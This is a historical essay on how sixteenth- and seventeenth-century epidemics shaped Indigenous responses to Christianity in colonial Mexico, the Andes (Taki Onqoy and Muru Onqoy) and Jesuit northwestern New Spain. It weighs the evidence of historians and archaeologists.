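The best genetic evidence comes from the earlier epidemic of 1545. In *Salmonella enterica genomes recovered from victims of a major 16th century epidemic*, Vågene, Campana and colleagues report finding the bacterium that causes paratyphoid fever in skeletons from a cemetery at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, in Oaxaca. Historical and archaeological evidence links the cemetery to that outbreak. They proposed only that the bacterium contributed to the deaths, and extending the diagnosis to 1576 is a guess. *Salmonella enterica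 from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* reports the same lineage in a Spanish soldier, so the disease was present on both sides of the Atlantic, but his case is a century too late to show which way it crossed.

Guzmán-Solís, Villa-Islas and colleagues (2021), in *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*, searched a more promising site, the mass graves at the Mexico City hospital where doctors had dissected victims of the 1576 epidemic. They recovered hepatitis B and a parvovirus, but no lethal bacterium. But they had chosen most of their samples because the teeth suggested African ancestry, so their results are weak evidence of what killed the Nahuas.

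If the virus was native to Mexico, the Spaniards did not bring it, but they probably made it deadlier. Under the encomienda, which gave colonists the labour and tribute of Indigenous communities, people were hungry and overworked. People at the time knew nothing of viruses and had to judge their priests and doctors by what they could see.

### Remedies tried in public

The colonial authorities responded visibly and on a large scale. The viceroy, Martín Enríquez, handed out flour and bread, had Mexico City cleaned and called all the doctors together, according to *The Ten Plagues of the New World* (Wieser, 2023). Hernández, the king's former physician, dissected corpses with the surgeon Alonso López de Hinojosos. He concluded that a poison was at work and prescribed theriac, a compound that European doctors gave for plague. Theriac worked badly, so he turned to a Nahua medicine, coanenepilli,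 but people kept dying. Evidently he did not think the epidemics had discredited Indigenous medicine.

Friars went from house to house, bringing food and clean clothes and cleaning up after the sick. The clergy carried an image of the Virgin of Remedios into Mexico City, and some people thought the procession had worked. The Augustinian chronicler Juan de Grijalva called it the only remedy that had any effect. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian descended from Tlaxcalan nobles, credited it with keeping the death toll below that of other epidemics. Nobody could know how many would have died without the procession, so believers could think their prayers had been answered even though so many people had died.

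People in the capital could also compare themselves with healthy Spaniards, which the Mexica there could not do during the 1520 epidemic. Hernández wrote that the disease struck Indigenous districts first and reached the Spaniards last. Pomar, who described Texcoco, wrote that the rich, who were well clothed and well cared for, suffered least. Indigenous writers emphasised that many Spaniards fell ill early in 1577. People could therefore explain the difference by wealth, or deny that it was very large, without concluding that God favoured the Spaniards.

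Some Indigenous people may have reacted with anger. The Dominican friar Agustín Dávila Padilla reported that those in Mexico City, jealous of the Spaniards' health, threw corpses into the water supply to poison it. This may never have happened, since he named nobody and the story resembles the Athenian rumour about the cisterns. But he knew the city, and he evidently found it believable that an epidemic that killed mostly Indigenous people would make them hate the Spaniards rather than draw them to Christianity.

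### Punishment for whose sins

The clergy had trouble explaining the deaths as punishment for idolatry, because the people dying were their own converts. The Jesuit Juan Sánchez Baquero reported that some Spaniards still attributed the epidemic to God's vengeance for the Indians' idolatry and cruelty, while others blamed a conjunction of Mars and Saturn. He saw strong reasons to believe that God was punishing other people's faults too, arguing that the Indians were going to heaven while the Spaniards were left without labourers.

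Grijalva compared the epidemic in Mexico to the plague God sent on King David's people to punish David. He thought God was angry with the Spaniards for their vanity and greed and had punished them by taking away their vassals. In his view, the vassals benefited, because death freed them from subjection and rewarded them for converting so quickly. The Franciscan Jerónimo de Mendieta agreed that God had sent the pestilence for the Indians' good. He thought God was filling the seats of heaven in order to bring the world to an end. During the epidemic of 1545, the Dominican Domingo de Betanzos had similarly predicted that the world would end within seventy years.

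Mendieta also had a more practical explanation, that all the pestilences came from "the black repartimiento", the draft that forced Indigenous towns to supply workers (quoted in Varella 2022, *A peste (da servidão) no índio fraco*). A reader could accept both explanations by seeing the deaths of drafted workers as God's punishment of the Spaniards for the draft.

These friars argued nearly the opposite of what McNeill thought both peoples believed. Wieser points out that they had an interest in doing so. If God was punishing the Indians for their sins, the friars had spent fifty years on people he had rejected. But if he was punishing the Spaniards, the mission had been worthwhile, however many of its members died.

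Not all the clergy defended their parishioners in this way. Bernardo de Santa María, a Dominican who helped write an official report on Nexapa in Oaxaca, claimed that the natural stench of Indigenous people could cause a pestilence. The doctors also blamed Indigenous habits. Hernández blamed the Indians' food, including chilli and maize, while López blamed tobacco, which he thought the Devil used to hide the pain that should have warned smokers they were ill.

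### Friars without a future

Mendieta's theology offered comfort to the dying but little to the church in Mexico, which would soon have no members if he was right. Hughes thinks many missionaries reached this conclusion. The first friars had hoped to create a new Christian society in the Americas, but "Millennial hope dissolved into Apocalyptic despair" (Hughes, quoted by Smith-Christopher). At first they had worked as nurses, and Kish (2021) explains in *New book explores how plague shaped Christianity in the Americas* that this care became a kind of sacrament for them. Many gave up after several months.

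According to Hughes, the Nahuas noticed the priests' absence. In an interview for Mexico News Daily's *How 16th-century epidemics made Mexico's Catholicism more indigenous*, she points to words in the Aubin Codex, a Nahuatl history of Tenochtitlan, that suggest the church had abandoned its people. If the codex describes anger at living priests who had stopped coming, it is evidence that the priests were losing legitimacy. But Malvido and Viesca note that help also dwindled because the helpers were exhausted, ill or dead. The head of the Franciscan house in Tlatelolco died in 1577, and the friar Alonso de Molina, who compiled a major Nahuatl dictionary, died when the disease returned. A family waiting for a priest might not have known whether he had lost heart or died.

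The archbishop, Pedro Moya de Contreras, had supported the relief effort and organised processions. Hughes says that he also planned for a church with far fewer Indigenous people in it, which she calls the church of the dead. He wanted to gather the survivors into fewer settlements, resettle some of the emptied land with Spaniards, and organise the church into dioceses under bishops. This gave the friars another reason to be gloomy, because a church run by bishops would have less room for the missions they had built.

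### What the elders told the king's officials

During the epidemic, the Crown asked Indigenous towns about their losses. In the 1570s Philip II ordered officials throughout his American territories to answer a long questionnaire. Their replies, from about 1577 to 1586, are known as the Relaciones geográficas, or geographical reports. The fifth question, as translated in *Causes of the physical degeneracy of Mexican Indians after the Spanish conquest*, asked whether a district had once had more or fewer people and why the number had changed. Spanish officials usually wrote the reports, but they interviewed local Indigenous elites, so the answers give a rare, though filtered, view of what elders thought.

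Many of them said that people used to be healthier. Pardo-Tomás (2014) took the title of his study of these explanations from such a remark, *«Antiguamente vivían más sanos que ahora»* ("in the old days they lived in better health than now"). According to the report from Ocopetlayuca, the disease was so severe because people's habits had changed since the conquest. Before it, they had eaten little, mostly wild plants and small creatures, gone naked and bathed at midnight. Now they ate more, wore clothes and no longer bathed like that. Hernández had blamed the Indigenous diet for the epidemic, whereas this report's explanation was that people had given much of it up. It is unclear how much of the idea came from the elders and how much from Vega, the official who compiled the report.

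In two places, Tuxcacuesco in western Mexico and Huatulco in Oaxaca, people went further and linked disease to the end of the old worship. At Huatulco, they recalled that their gods used to tell them how to cure the sick. This is the most direct evidence that Christianity lost legitimacy because of disease, and it is more credible because it was dangerous to tell a Spanish official. But the reports do not identify the speakers, so it is unclear whether a few old men or most of the town held this view.

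People at Tiripetío, in Michoacán, gave the opposite explanation. They said God had let their ancestors live longer to give them more time to reject the Devil, and was taking people sooner now that they were good Christians. This is so close to Mendieta's reasoning that they may have heard it from a friar, but they could also have found it consoling.

Elsewhere, including at Texcoco, the informants said they did not know why so many had died. The anthropologist Barry Isaac, whom Wieser quotes, suspects they were being careful, because they dared not credit their old gods with such power and were not yet ready to credit the Christian one. But they may have been telling the truth, since neither the doctors nor the friars could agree on a cause.

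*Causes of the physical degeneracy of Mexican Indians after the Spanish conquest* presents the answers of elders in eight towns as new light on deaths that people had generally attributed to Spanish cruelty. The answers are poor evidence against that explanation because the elders, whatever they believed, had good reason not to tell a royal official that Spaniards were working them to death, which would have meant accusing his government.

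Indigenous historians were equally cautious. Chimalpahin wrote that the suffering of 1576 was the will of God, and Muñoz Camargo mentioned "our sins", but neither named a sin that had caused it. None of the Indigenous writers whom Wieser discusses concluded that God preferred the Spaniards.

### The towns and their churches

Hughes's strongest evidence is what the survivors did. Church bells tolled for every death until there were too many to mark. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *The Church of the Dead*, she found that Spaniards neglected the bells and Indigenous people began tending and ringing them. They also founded hospitals and clinics, where they organised care somewhat independently of the Spanish authorities. In the towns' own records, Hughes found communities insisting that they were in charge of the church. Their elders' authority often mattered more to them than that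 of a difficult Spanish priest.

The towns, called pueblos de indios, also needed to show that their land still belonged to them, because after so many deaths it could look empty. The archbishop was among the churchmen interested in what would happen to it. Hughes studies maps on which Indigenous mapmakers asserted that their communities still possessed their territory. She also reads these maps as religious statements, in which the town and its land formed a sacred whole.

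Smith-Christopher and the Publishers Weekly reviewer both praise her argument, and Smith-Christopher calls this chapter perhaps the most strikingly creative in the book. But the maps are better evidence of a claim to land than of a theology. Someone defending a boundary before Spanish officials had good reason to present the town as Christian, whatever its people believed.

The word "community" also needs some caution, because the surviving Indigenous records come overwhelmingly from nobles. Wieser describes them as intermediaries who collected taxes for the Spaniards and kept a share. They defended traditional rights or helped enforce colonial rule, depending on which suited them better. Conquerors and their heirs justified taking Indigenous land and labour by calling the Indians sinners. Nobles who could show that they were good Christians weakened that argument and protected their own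 titles. So when a town's leaders said that the church was under their care, they may have been speaking for their neighbours, for themselves, or for both.

Still, when the friars stopped coming, survivors rang the church bells and competed with Spanish priests for control of the buildings. People don't usually take on extra work for an institution they have stopped believing in, which suggests that disease had not destroyed the legitimacy of Christianity. Some priests evidently lost respect, but survivors still valued the offices those priests had failed to fill.

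Hughes therefore says that Christianity in Mexico "spread in spite of these diseases and not because of them". She is right about 1576, when the epidemic killed parishioners and drove missionaries to despair. Her claim is less certain for the whole century. Most of these towns had accepted baptism long before, under a conquest they could not undo, and an earlier epidemic may have influenced some of those decisions.

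The towns had accepted the conquerors' religion partly as an act of submission, and in the 1580s they were still paying tribute to a Spanish king. But by then the religion also helped them stay together as communities. Through the church, survivors could bury their dead, care for the sick and keep elders in office. The church also gave them an argument for keeping their land that a Spanish court or bishop would find hard to dismiss. Wampanoag churches later did much the same in New England.

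## The Andes in the 1560s: Taki Onqoy and the return of the huacas

In the 1560s, preachers in the highlands of Peru told villagers to stay out of churches, warning that the old gods were about to kill everyone who had accepted baptism. Nahua survivors of the 1576 epidemic, by contrast, rang church bells that Spaniards had neglected.

Historians call this movement Taki Onqoy, a Quechua phrase usually translated as "dancing sickness" or "singing sickness". A Spanish priest, Luis de Olivera, came across it in 1564 at Parinacochas, south of Huamanga (now Ayacucho). By then Spaniards had ruled most of Peru for about thirty years, although Inca royal heirs still held a small independent state in the mountains of Vilcabamba. Wachtel (2024), in *The Return of the Inca*, dates major epidemics to 1546 and 1558–59, after the one that preceded the Inca civil war and Pizarro's arrival. Taki Onqoy, with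 its prophets and promise of a new world, closely fits Wallace's idea of a revitalization movement.

### Baptism as a cause of death

The fullest account comes from Cristóbal de Molina, a priest who preached in Quechua in front of Cuzco cathedral and wrote a treatise on Inca religion around 1574. *The Taki Onqoy and the Andean Nation* (Mumford 1998) translates its main passages into English.

The preachers spoke for the huacas, the sacred beings whom Andeans worshipped in mountains, springs, stones and ancestors. They described the conquest as a fight between gods, in which the Spaniards defeated the Indians because the Christian God had defeated the huacas when Pizarro came. Now, they said, all the huacas that the Christians had burned were alive again and had gathered in two armies, one behind the huaca of Pachacamac, on the coast, and the other behind that of Lake Titicaca. This time the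 huacas would beat God, and the sea would rise and drown the Spanish cities. One witness reported this as the coming end of God's mita, the turn of labour that Andean communities served in rotation.

The preachers said that the huacas were also angry with Andeans. Nobody was pouring maize beer for the huacas or bringing them sacrifices, so they wandered through the air parched and starving. They would kill everyone who had accepted baptism and did not give up Christianity. Jerónimo Martín, a priest who took part in the campaign against the movement, testified in 1570 that the preachers threatened death to those who refused. They said that some would walk with their heads on the ground and their feet in the air, and others would turn into deer or vicuñas. According to *Mito y milenarismo en los Andes* (Curatola, 1977), the preachers also said that the huacas had sown the fields with worms,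 which would eat the hearts of the Spaniards, their livestock and the Andean converts.

Like the people in McNeill's argument, these preachers thought that gods punished people with death, but they drew the opposite conclusion about which god to turn to. In their view, a family that had accepted baptism and then lost its children had offended the huacas and needed to return to them. The health of the Spaniards did not contradict this, because the preachers taught that God had made the Spaniards, Castile and its animals and food, while the huacas had made the Andeans, their land and their food. Presumably, then, Spaniards who went to Mass were doing what their maker wanted, while Andeans who went were deserting theirs, although no witness says this explicitly.

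Followers therefore had to give up Spanish food and clothes, stay away from church, ignore the priest when he called and stop using their Christian names. They fasted for several days without salt, chilli or coloured maize, and abstained from sex. Curatola writes that when preachers reached a village, they asked for whatever remained of the huacas that missionaries had burned. They poured maize beer over the remains, rubbed them with white maize flour and put them back where they had stood in Inca times. Then they told the villagers that the huacas gave them health, children and fields.

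People also blamed the Spaniards directly. Molina reported a rumour from about 1560 that Spain had sent men to Peru to collect Indians' body fat as the only cure for a certain disease. Andeans became so afraid that they would not carry firewood or grass to a Spaniard's house, in case he killed them inside for their fat. Both stories gave people who believed them a reason to avoid Spaniards rather than ask Spanish priests for protection.

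### Huacas in human bodies

The preachers said that the huacas now entered people and spoke through them, rather than from stones and springs as before. The possessed trembled, rolled on the ground, pulled faces and threw stones. After they had rested, others nervously approached to ask what they felt, and the possessed named the huaca that had entered them. In testimony quoted in Santa María's *Taki Onqoy* (2017), Olivera described how people painted the faces of the possessed red, placed them in enclosures and worshipped them there with llamas, cloth, silver and maize. The whole village then danced and drank for two or three days. Molina added that some people threw themselves off cliffs or into rivers as offerings.

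Possession made the huacas much harder to destroy. A priest could burn a stone, but not a huaca that moved from one villager to another. Possession also gave authority to people who might otherwise have had none. A witness remembered six or seven boys and girls in the movement who wandered about as though they had lost their wits. The preachers told people to confess to them instead of to Spanish priests.

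The best-known leader, Juan Chocne, said he carried with him someone the others could not see, who told him what to teach. Curatola describes him as a kuraka, or local lord, who had studied with missionaries in his youth. Some women in the movement called themselves Santa María and Santa María Magdalena, and people revered them as saints. This is odd in a movement that forbade Christian names. Wachtel suggests the women may have hoped to turn the power of the Christian saints against the Spaniards, or the ban may have been less strict than Molina believed.

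### Olivera's discovery and Albornoz's career

Olivera had been fighting the huacas of Parinacochas for years before he heard of Taki Onqoy. According to a 1562 certificate that Guibovich Pérez found in the archives (*Cristobal de Albornoz y el Taki Onqoy*, 1991), he had destroyed 700 principal huacas and more than 8,000 lesser idols, and removed 120 ritual specialists from office. Two years later he found that people were saying the burned huacas had come back to life. This claim must have meant a great deal in villages where a priest had recently burned the huacas.

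Olivera punished offenders and warned the authorities in Lima and elsewhere. But another priest, Cristóbal de Albornoz, became famous for suppressing the movement. He was trying to build a career, and Guibovich Pérez estimates that he reached Peru only in early 1567. The canons of Cuzco cathedral sent him to Huamanga to inspect the local clergy and, mainly, to collect tithes that the colonists who held encomiendas there had refused to pay. He seems to have failed to collect them.

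In February and March 1570 Albornoz interrupted his inspection to have witnesses testify to his services. In one of his questions, he said that he had discovered the sect and that it had eight thousand preachers. Most witnesses repeated his wording. Eight thousand seems too many preachers for the number of people available to listen to them, so the figure probably included followers. It is also suspiciously similar to Olivera's eight thousand idols, and may just have meant "a great many".

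The campaign itself did take place. On reaching a village, Albornoz assembled the people for a procession, a Mass and a sermon in Quechua, which could be repeated up to four times a day until they informed on themselves and one another. He then burned the huacas in public. He had sorcerers flogged and their hair cut off, and made them wear the tall paper hats of penitents. Others had to work for life in the village church or live under guard in a house beside it. He sent the leaders to Cuzco, where they recanted in tears after a sermon by Molina. Kurakas who had protected the preachers received lighter punishments. In one district they walked barefoot in a procession with ropes round their necks and paid towards the building of churches.

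The encomenderos, who were still withholding their tithes, testified warmly for Albornoz. Several had shares in the region's Spanish gold and silver mines, which were short of workers. On 12 September 1569 the town council of Huamanga discussed how to force the Lucanas and Andamarcas to work there. Two weeks later it sent a magistrate, who was also the encomendero of both peoples, to help Albornoz. The villagers' Spanish masters had a strong interest in treating disobedience as heresy, whatever the villagers believed about the huacas.

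Albornoz became a canon of Cuzco within about a year of the testimony. By 1584 he hoped to become its bishop, but the Council of the Indies turned him down.

### How large the movement was

According to Mumford, everything historians know about Taki Onqoy is based on three texts that two Cuzco priests wrote within about twenty years of its discovery: Molina's treatise, the testimonies that Albornoz gathered on his own behalf between 1569 and 1584, and Albornoz's manual from the early 1580s on finding and destroying huacas. The chronology in *The Life and Times of Cristóbal de Molina* states that both Molina and Olivera took part in the campaigns against native religion, so they were not detached witnesses.

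For a long time, few historians took much interest in Taki Onqoy. A standard survey of 1946 gave it less than one page out of eighty. In 1964 the Peruvian historian Luis Millones published an article based on Albornoz's testimonies, which nobody had studied before. Many Peruvians were beginning to trace their national identity to the conquered instead of the conquerors, and a forgotten resistance movement was the kind of history they wanted. Millones soon found traces of it as late as 1613 and as far away as the Argentine border. Although nobody had recorded a battle, by 1971 the French scholar Pierre Duviols was calling it the most important Indigenous rebellion of the sixteenth century.

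Molina claimed that the apostasy reached Lima, Cuzco and La Paz. Guibovich Pérez, after reading the testimonies closely, places it only in parts of what are now Ayacucho, Apurímac and Huancavelica. Millones, in *Mesianismo en América hispana*, has since pointed to a ritual of the same name at Oruro, in modern Bolivia. But Wachtel notes that the priest who reported it in the 1580s described an ecstatic dance with a different name in Aymara. The priest compared it to the taki onqoy of Cuzco but said nothing about huacas returning to life. Similar dances were probably common in the Andes, so a dance alone is poor evidence of the movement.

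Two historians went further in 1992. Juan Carlos Estenssoro argued that priests outside the religious orders used the affair to discredit the Dominicans, who ran some of the parishes concerned and tolerated native dancing. If he was right, the accounts of trembling and rolling could be hostile descriptions of ordinary dances. Gabriela Ramos found no good reason to believe that an organised movement had existed. She pointed out that it is absent from Albornoz's first set of testimonies, from 1569.

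That silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guibovich Pérez shows that Albornoz arranged for those testimonies in January 1569, before he had toured the countryside around Huamanga. There is also a little evidence outside his petitions. The Huamanga council recorded in September 1569 that he was finding many things harmful to Christianity among the natives. In February 1570 an inquisitor in Lima reported that baptised Indians around Huamanga were publicly teaching that the priests' doctrine was false. Felipe Guaman Poma de Ayala, an Andean chronicler who said he had served under Albornoz, later mentioned the taki onqoy among those Albornoz had punished. None of this confirms the armies of huacas or the eight thousand preachers, and Albornoz could have been the source of the Spanish reports, but he is unlikely to have invented the movement entirely. It was probably a local movement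 of uncertain size that he made to look like a conspiracy across half of Peru.

### The excavations at Iglesiachayoq

Archaeologists have recently found evidence that does not depend on Albornoz's witnesses. Norman directed excavations at Iglesiachayoq, in the Chicha-Soras Valley of Ayacucho, which historians already knew as a centre of the movement, and describes the results in *An Archaeology of Taki Onqoy* (2019). Part of the population had avoided Spanish goods and foods at home. People had also cleaned outdoor enclosures away from the church, which Norman connects with public rituals. Some had taken the much greater risk of removing their dead from the church.

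A house without Spanish goods may only have belonged to a poor family. Poverty is a weaker explanation for the empty graves, since somebody had to dig up a relative on ground that the priest controlled. But a family might have wanted its dead back among their ancestors without having heard of Juan Chocne. Norman relies on the written descriptions to identify these practices as Taki Onqoy, so her finds support the documents but cannot fully replace them.

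The differences between households are perhaps Norman's most valuable result. In her earlier paper, *Revitalizing Native Practices in the Face of Colonialism* (2018), she concludes that some people seem to have committed themselves fully, while others, caught between the Spanish authorities and the movement's local followers, tried to placate both. One would expect this if people were unsure which side would win, since a villager who kept the fasts and also went to Mass would be protected whether or not the huacas returned.

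### What the documents say about sickness

Wachtel thinks the epidemics were central to Taki Onqoy. He writes that the Andean population fell by about 80 percent in the first half-century of colonial rule, and that disease struck mainly Andeans while Europeans seemed to be spared. He argues that the movement's preachers explained these disasters as the revenge of neglected huacas.

But his evidence does not quite support this. In the passages he quotes from Molina and Martín, the preachers threaten converts with future death, but do not say that the huacas had sent the epidemic of 1558 or any other outbreak. In Guibovich Pérez's summary of the testimony, the huacas will send diseases, but to the Spaniards. Wachtel also suggests that the dance was meant to ward off disease and heal people. He bases this on "the context of the epidemics" and on a similar movement thirty years later, but no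 witness from the 1560s describes the dance as a cure.

The name Taki Onqoy is weak evidence of a link to epidemics. Curatola takes *onqoy* ("sickness") as a reference to the epidemics of the period, and traces the movement to older rituals for driving disease away. But the word could just as well refer to the trembling of the possessed. Molina says only that followers used the name for a kind of song.

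There is also some doubt about how badly Huamanga suffered. The historian Steve Stern, whose work Mumford discusses, estimated that epidemics killed only 0.5 percent of the region's people a year, which would amount to about one person in seven over thirty years. Wachtel's figure for the Andes as a whole implies an average loss of more than 3 percent a year. Stern thought that people in Huamanga had coped fairly well materially and joined Taki Onqoy to purge themselves of guilt for having worked with the Spaniards. Such guilt is difficult to find in the documents, because priests wrote them about people they were punishing.

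The Peruvian historian Rafael Varón, whom Guibovich Pérez summarises, gives a gloomier picture of Parinacochas. The population there had fallen considerably, Spaniards were demanding workers for their mines, and a severe famine struck in the mid-1560s. The famine probably deserves more attention than it has had, because food comes up constantly in the testimony. The huacas were described as starving, and Chocne said that his invisible companion gave people their food. According to Molina, the leaders confessed in Cuzco that they were poor and had taken up preaching to eat, although by then they had good reason to tell the court whatever it wanted to hear.

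The demand for labour also gave people a practical reason to follow the preachers' advice, whether or not the huacas returned. Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy, wrote in 1571 that Andean preachers were telling people to hide old mines and treasure, because the Christians would leave the country if they found none.

Epidemics may well have made the preachers' threats of sudden death believable to people who remembered the outbreak of 1558. But nothing in the testimony shows that disease started the movement. The famine, the mines and Olivera's burning of the huacas were all closer to it in time and place.

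### The Incas of Vilcabamba and the mercury mines

Molina and Albornoz blamed the movement on the Incas of Vilcabamba. In his manual, Albornoz claimed that the Incas sent out Spanish-speaking Indians to preach the return of the official Inca huacas. These agents supposedly found the keepers of rival local huacas, danced and drank with them, and then killed them. Curatola also links the movement to Vilcabamba, but thinks that the Inca ruler Titu Cusi tried to turn an existing movement into a general uprising, and that his supporters stored weapons and food until informers gave them away.

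Some of the preachers of Taki Onqoy may have hoped for an Inca restoration, but there is no good evidence that they took orders from Vilcabamba. If they had, the movement would have been an attempt by an old dynasty to recover its authority. But as Varón observed, none of the documents from Vilcabamba mention the movement. Its pantheon also left out the Sun, the chief god of the Incas. And while the preachers rejected everything Spanish, the rulers of Vilcabamba used guns and even admitted missionaries. Albornoz had much to gain from the story of a link to Vilcabamba, because it made a quarrel over village shrines part of a war the Crown cared about.

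Santa María, a Peruvian doctor, proposes a purely medical cause. He believes the singing and dancing were the slurred speech and unsteady movements of people with mercury poisoning. Spaniards were refining mercury at Paras from 1560 and at Huancavelica from 1564. He interprets the huacas entering people's bodies as mercury vapour entering their lungs. Molina also reported a belief that food came from someone who travelled through the air in a kind of basket, and Santa María takes the basket to be the hood over a smelting furnace.

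Mercury poisoning does not explain Taki Onqoy, although it certainly sickened and killed many workers at Huancavelica. Pamo Reyna (2017) gives the reasons in *Taki onqoy, ¿epidemia de intoxicación por exposición al mercurio?* The movement covered a much larger area than the mercury mines and lasted about a decade, while the mining went on for far longer. Spaniards already knew mercury poisoning from their own mines at Almadén, and people who could barely walk or speak would hardly have gathered to sing and dance. Santa María also changed the captions on drawings by Guaman Poma. He labels one as showing excessive salivation in mercury patients, but its original caption describes drunkenness. The dates also fit poorly, since Huancavelica's mines had only just opened when Olivera found the movement far to the south.

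### Smallpox and the huacas in the 1590s

Molina wrote that the apostasy lasted more than seven years and ended after its predictions had failed and the last Inca was dead. Toledo had Tupac Amaru, the last ruler of Vilcabamba, beheaded in Cuzco in 1572. But the argument against baptism returned around 1590, and this time the sources explicitly link it to an epidemic.

People called this later movement Muru Onqoy, the "spots disease", after the smallpox that was killing them. In 1591, Curatola reports, a Spanish-speaking Andean at Huaquirca, in the province of Aymaraes, announced that the huaca Picti would destroy the whole province with the disease unless people returned to their old rites. He won over the kurakas first, and several villages then followed him up a mountain to make sacrifices. In the province of Vilcas people threw crosses, rosaries, hats and shoes into the street. They turned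 away from any cross they passed because they thought it caused the sickness. Five years later another preacher told villagers that the measles and smallpox of recent years were a punishment for becoming Christians, and more than two thousand people climbed a mountain with him at night.

Jesuits recorded the events of the early 1590s, and an Augustinian friar independently described those of 1596. Neither order had any reason to invent parishioners who blamed baptism for smallpox. Their reports cannot prove that people in Huamanga reasoned the same way in 1564, but they show that Andeans could interpret an epidemic as a reason to leave the church. Some kurakas gained authority this way. One declared every Catholic marriage void and told the men to take new wives from among the young women who served the huaca.

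## Jesuit missions and revolts in northwestern New Spain, 1590s–1620s

In the Andes around 1590, preachers who blamed baptism for smallpox drew whole villages away from the church. Jesuits in northwestern Mexico faced the same accusation, but they baptised tens of thousands of people there over the next thirty years.

The region covers the modern states of Sinaloa and Sonora, with parts of Durango and Chihuahua. Farming peoples such as the Mayo and the Yaqui lived along the rivers flowing to the Pacific. The Acaxee and Xixime lived farther inland, in the Sierra Madre, and the Tepehuan lived mostly on the eastern side of the mountains. The Jesuits founded their first permanent mission in the region in 1591, at San Felipe on the Sinaloa River. By 1650, according to Reff, they had baptised more than 400,000 people. Only thirteen priests served all the missions on the Pacific side in 1614, and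 about twice as many in 1626, so they could hardly have forced so many people to accept baptism by themselves.

### Priests in place of chiefs and healers

Reff (1985) argued in *The Demographic and Cultural Consequences of Old World Disease* that epidemics accounted for much of the Jesuits' success. In his account, as Spaniards opened mines further north in the second half of the sixteenth century, their traffic carried smallpox and other diseases up from central Mexico. He thinks that by 1590 many communities in the northwest were suffering repeated outbreaks, although few of them had seen a missionary.

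A village that suddenly loses between a quarter and two-fifths of its people has trouble clearing fields, repairing irrigation canals or organising a communal hunt. Reff argues that such losses also undermined chiefs, whose standing depended on the surplus crops they controlled and the trade those crops made possible. When the surplus disappeared, chiefs had much less to give away and lost much of their influence. Marriage alliances between leading families also broke down, because a family that owed another a bride might no longer have a daughter. This part of Reff's argument, unlike McNeill's, does not depend on people believing that the chief had offended a god.

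Reff thinks ritual specialists lost followers because they could neither explain the deaths nor stop them. When a healer said a patient was dying, the relatives often left, even though the patient may have needed only water. Some families later killed the healer. But Reff infers the killings in these years mostly from later records, so it is unclear how common they were in the 1590s.

Reff writes that the Jesuits filled a void left by "the death or failure" of native religious leaders. An epidemic could kill a healer or undermine his legitimacy if he failed to stop it, and Reff seldom has the evidence to show which happened in a particular village.

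He has much better evidence for what the Jesuits provided. People in the missions worked three days a week on communal land. The priest sold part of the surplus and gave some out at feasts and in bad years. During a famine in 1655, two Yaqui missions distributed 6,000 rations a day for four months. Priests gave the sick food, water, and shelter, and treated them with local remedies and medicines from Mexico. They also led processions against disease and held rites for rain and good harvests. Every day the priest or his assistants stood at the church door and told people what work to do, much as chiefs had once done from earth platforms.

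Earlier historians, such as Herbert Bolton, thought that people had come to the missions for Spanish tools, crops and crafts. Reff argues against this fairly convincingly. A priest reported in 1777 that among the Tarahumara of Chihuahua, wheat yielded ten times the seed and maize at least forty times. The Jesuit Francisco Xavier de Faria wrote in 1657 that oxen died of the heat and that the missions had few artisans. Faria was answering charges that the Jesuits were getting rich at the Indians' expense, so he had reason to make the missions sound poor, but two laymen who knew Sinaloa had given similar testimony in 1638. Reff makes an exception for cattle, which people could eat when they were too ill to hunt.

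### Counting the baptised and the dead

The Jesuits seldom recorded how many people an epidemic had killed, perhaps because critics were already accusing them of mistreating the Indians. Reff therefore compares how many people the Jesuits baptised with how many they later counted in the missions. By 1624 they had baptised 106,000 people on the Pacific side, but a census that year found only about 67,000. By 1638 they had baptised about 300,000 in the whole northwest, of whom he thinks some 200,000 had died. By 1678 total baptisms had passed 500,000, and the missions held about 63,000 people.

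The gap between the two figures includes more than epidemic deaths. Many of the baptised would have died over several decades even without smallpox. The census also leaves out anyone who had run away, and priests made a point of baptising people who were about to die. The fall in the missions' own population is harder to attribute to these other causes.

Reff estimates that about 60,000 Yaqui lived on the lower Yaqui River in about 1565, when the soldier Baltasar de Obregón reported 15,000 men there. Reff assumes that Obregón meant men aged 16 to 50, and he multiplies by four because that group made up about a quarter of Mexico's population in 1930. The Jesuits found about 35,000 people when they began work there in 1617, and they counted 20,450 in 1624. Reff puts the population at 7,549 in 1678.

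The first of these figures is by far the weakest because, as Reff says, Obregón wanted to impress the Crown with his knowledge of the north. The calculated loss of 25,000 people before the first mission depends on his estimate and on a twentieth-century age structure. Reff attributes that loss to the outbreaks of 1606–07, 1611–12 and 1616–17, or to earlier ones.

Some other evidence suggests that disease arrived before the priests. A Jesuit found smallpox among the southern Tarahumara in 1607, decades before the Jesuits set up missions for them. In the Sonora Valley, archaeologists found that people had abandoned the three largest villages in about 1600, and the Jesuits who arrived in 1638–39 saw only scattered hamlets. But Reff admits that drought or war can empty a village in much the same way.

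The link between disease and population decline is stronger inside the missions. Around San Felipe, the Cahita and their Ocoroni neighbours fell from about 15,000 people to 4,000 by 1604, after epidemics in 1593 and 1601–02. The region had few major outbreaks between the epidemic of 1623–25 and about 1638, and its harvests were good. Reff estimates that these peoples numbered 2,350 in 1624 and 2,325 in 1638. Their numbers fell again when the epidemics resumed.

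### What people wanted from baptism

Ambrogio, in *Administration and native perceptions of baptism at the Jesuit peripheries*, explains that in the early days of a mission the Jesuits generally baptised adults only when they were dying. They doubted that healthy adults understood the doctrine and feared that they would abandon it. In 1622, for example, two priests visiting the Ayvino villages of Sonora baptised 402 infants and six sick adults. Under this rule, an epidemic would produce more baptisms even if nobody's beliefs had changed, so a rise in baptisms during an epidemic is not enough to show that people were turning to Christianity.

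The rule also gave people good reason to think that baptism was deadly, because they kept seeing people die after it. Ambrogio writes that this belief spread throughout Sinaloa and the Sierra Madre, usually encouraged by local religious leaders trying to regain their influence. Some mothers still brought their children to be baptized, but at a ceremony among the Yaqui in 1617, some wiped away the salt that the priest had put in their children's mouths. Elsewhere in Sinaloa, mothers slipped away during the ceremony to wash their babies in the river.

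Ambrogio argues that people saw the priest as a kind of healer and believed that a healer who could cure could also kill. Most of his evidence comes from Chile and the Gran Chaco, but the Jesuit who described the Yaqui mothers interpreted their behaviour in the same way. If Ambrogio is right, a death after baptism did not necessarily discredit the priest. People could take it as a sign that he had real power, and might then try to stay on good terms with him or get rid of him.

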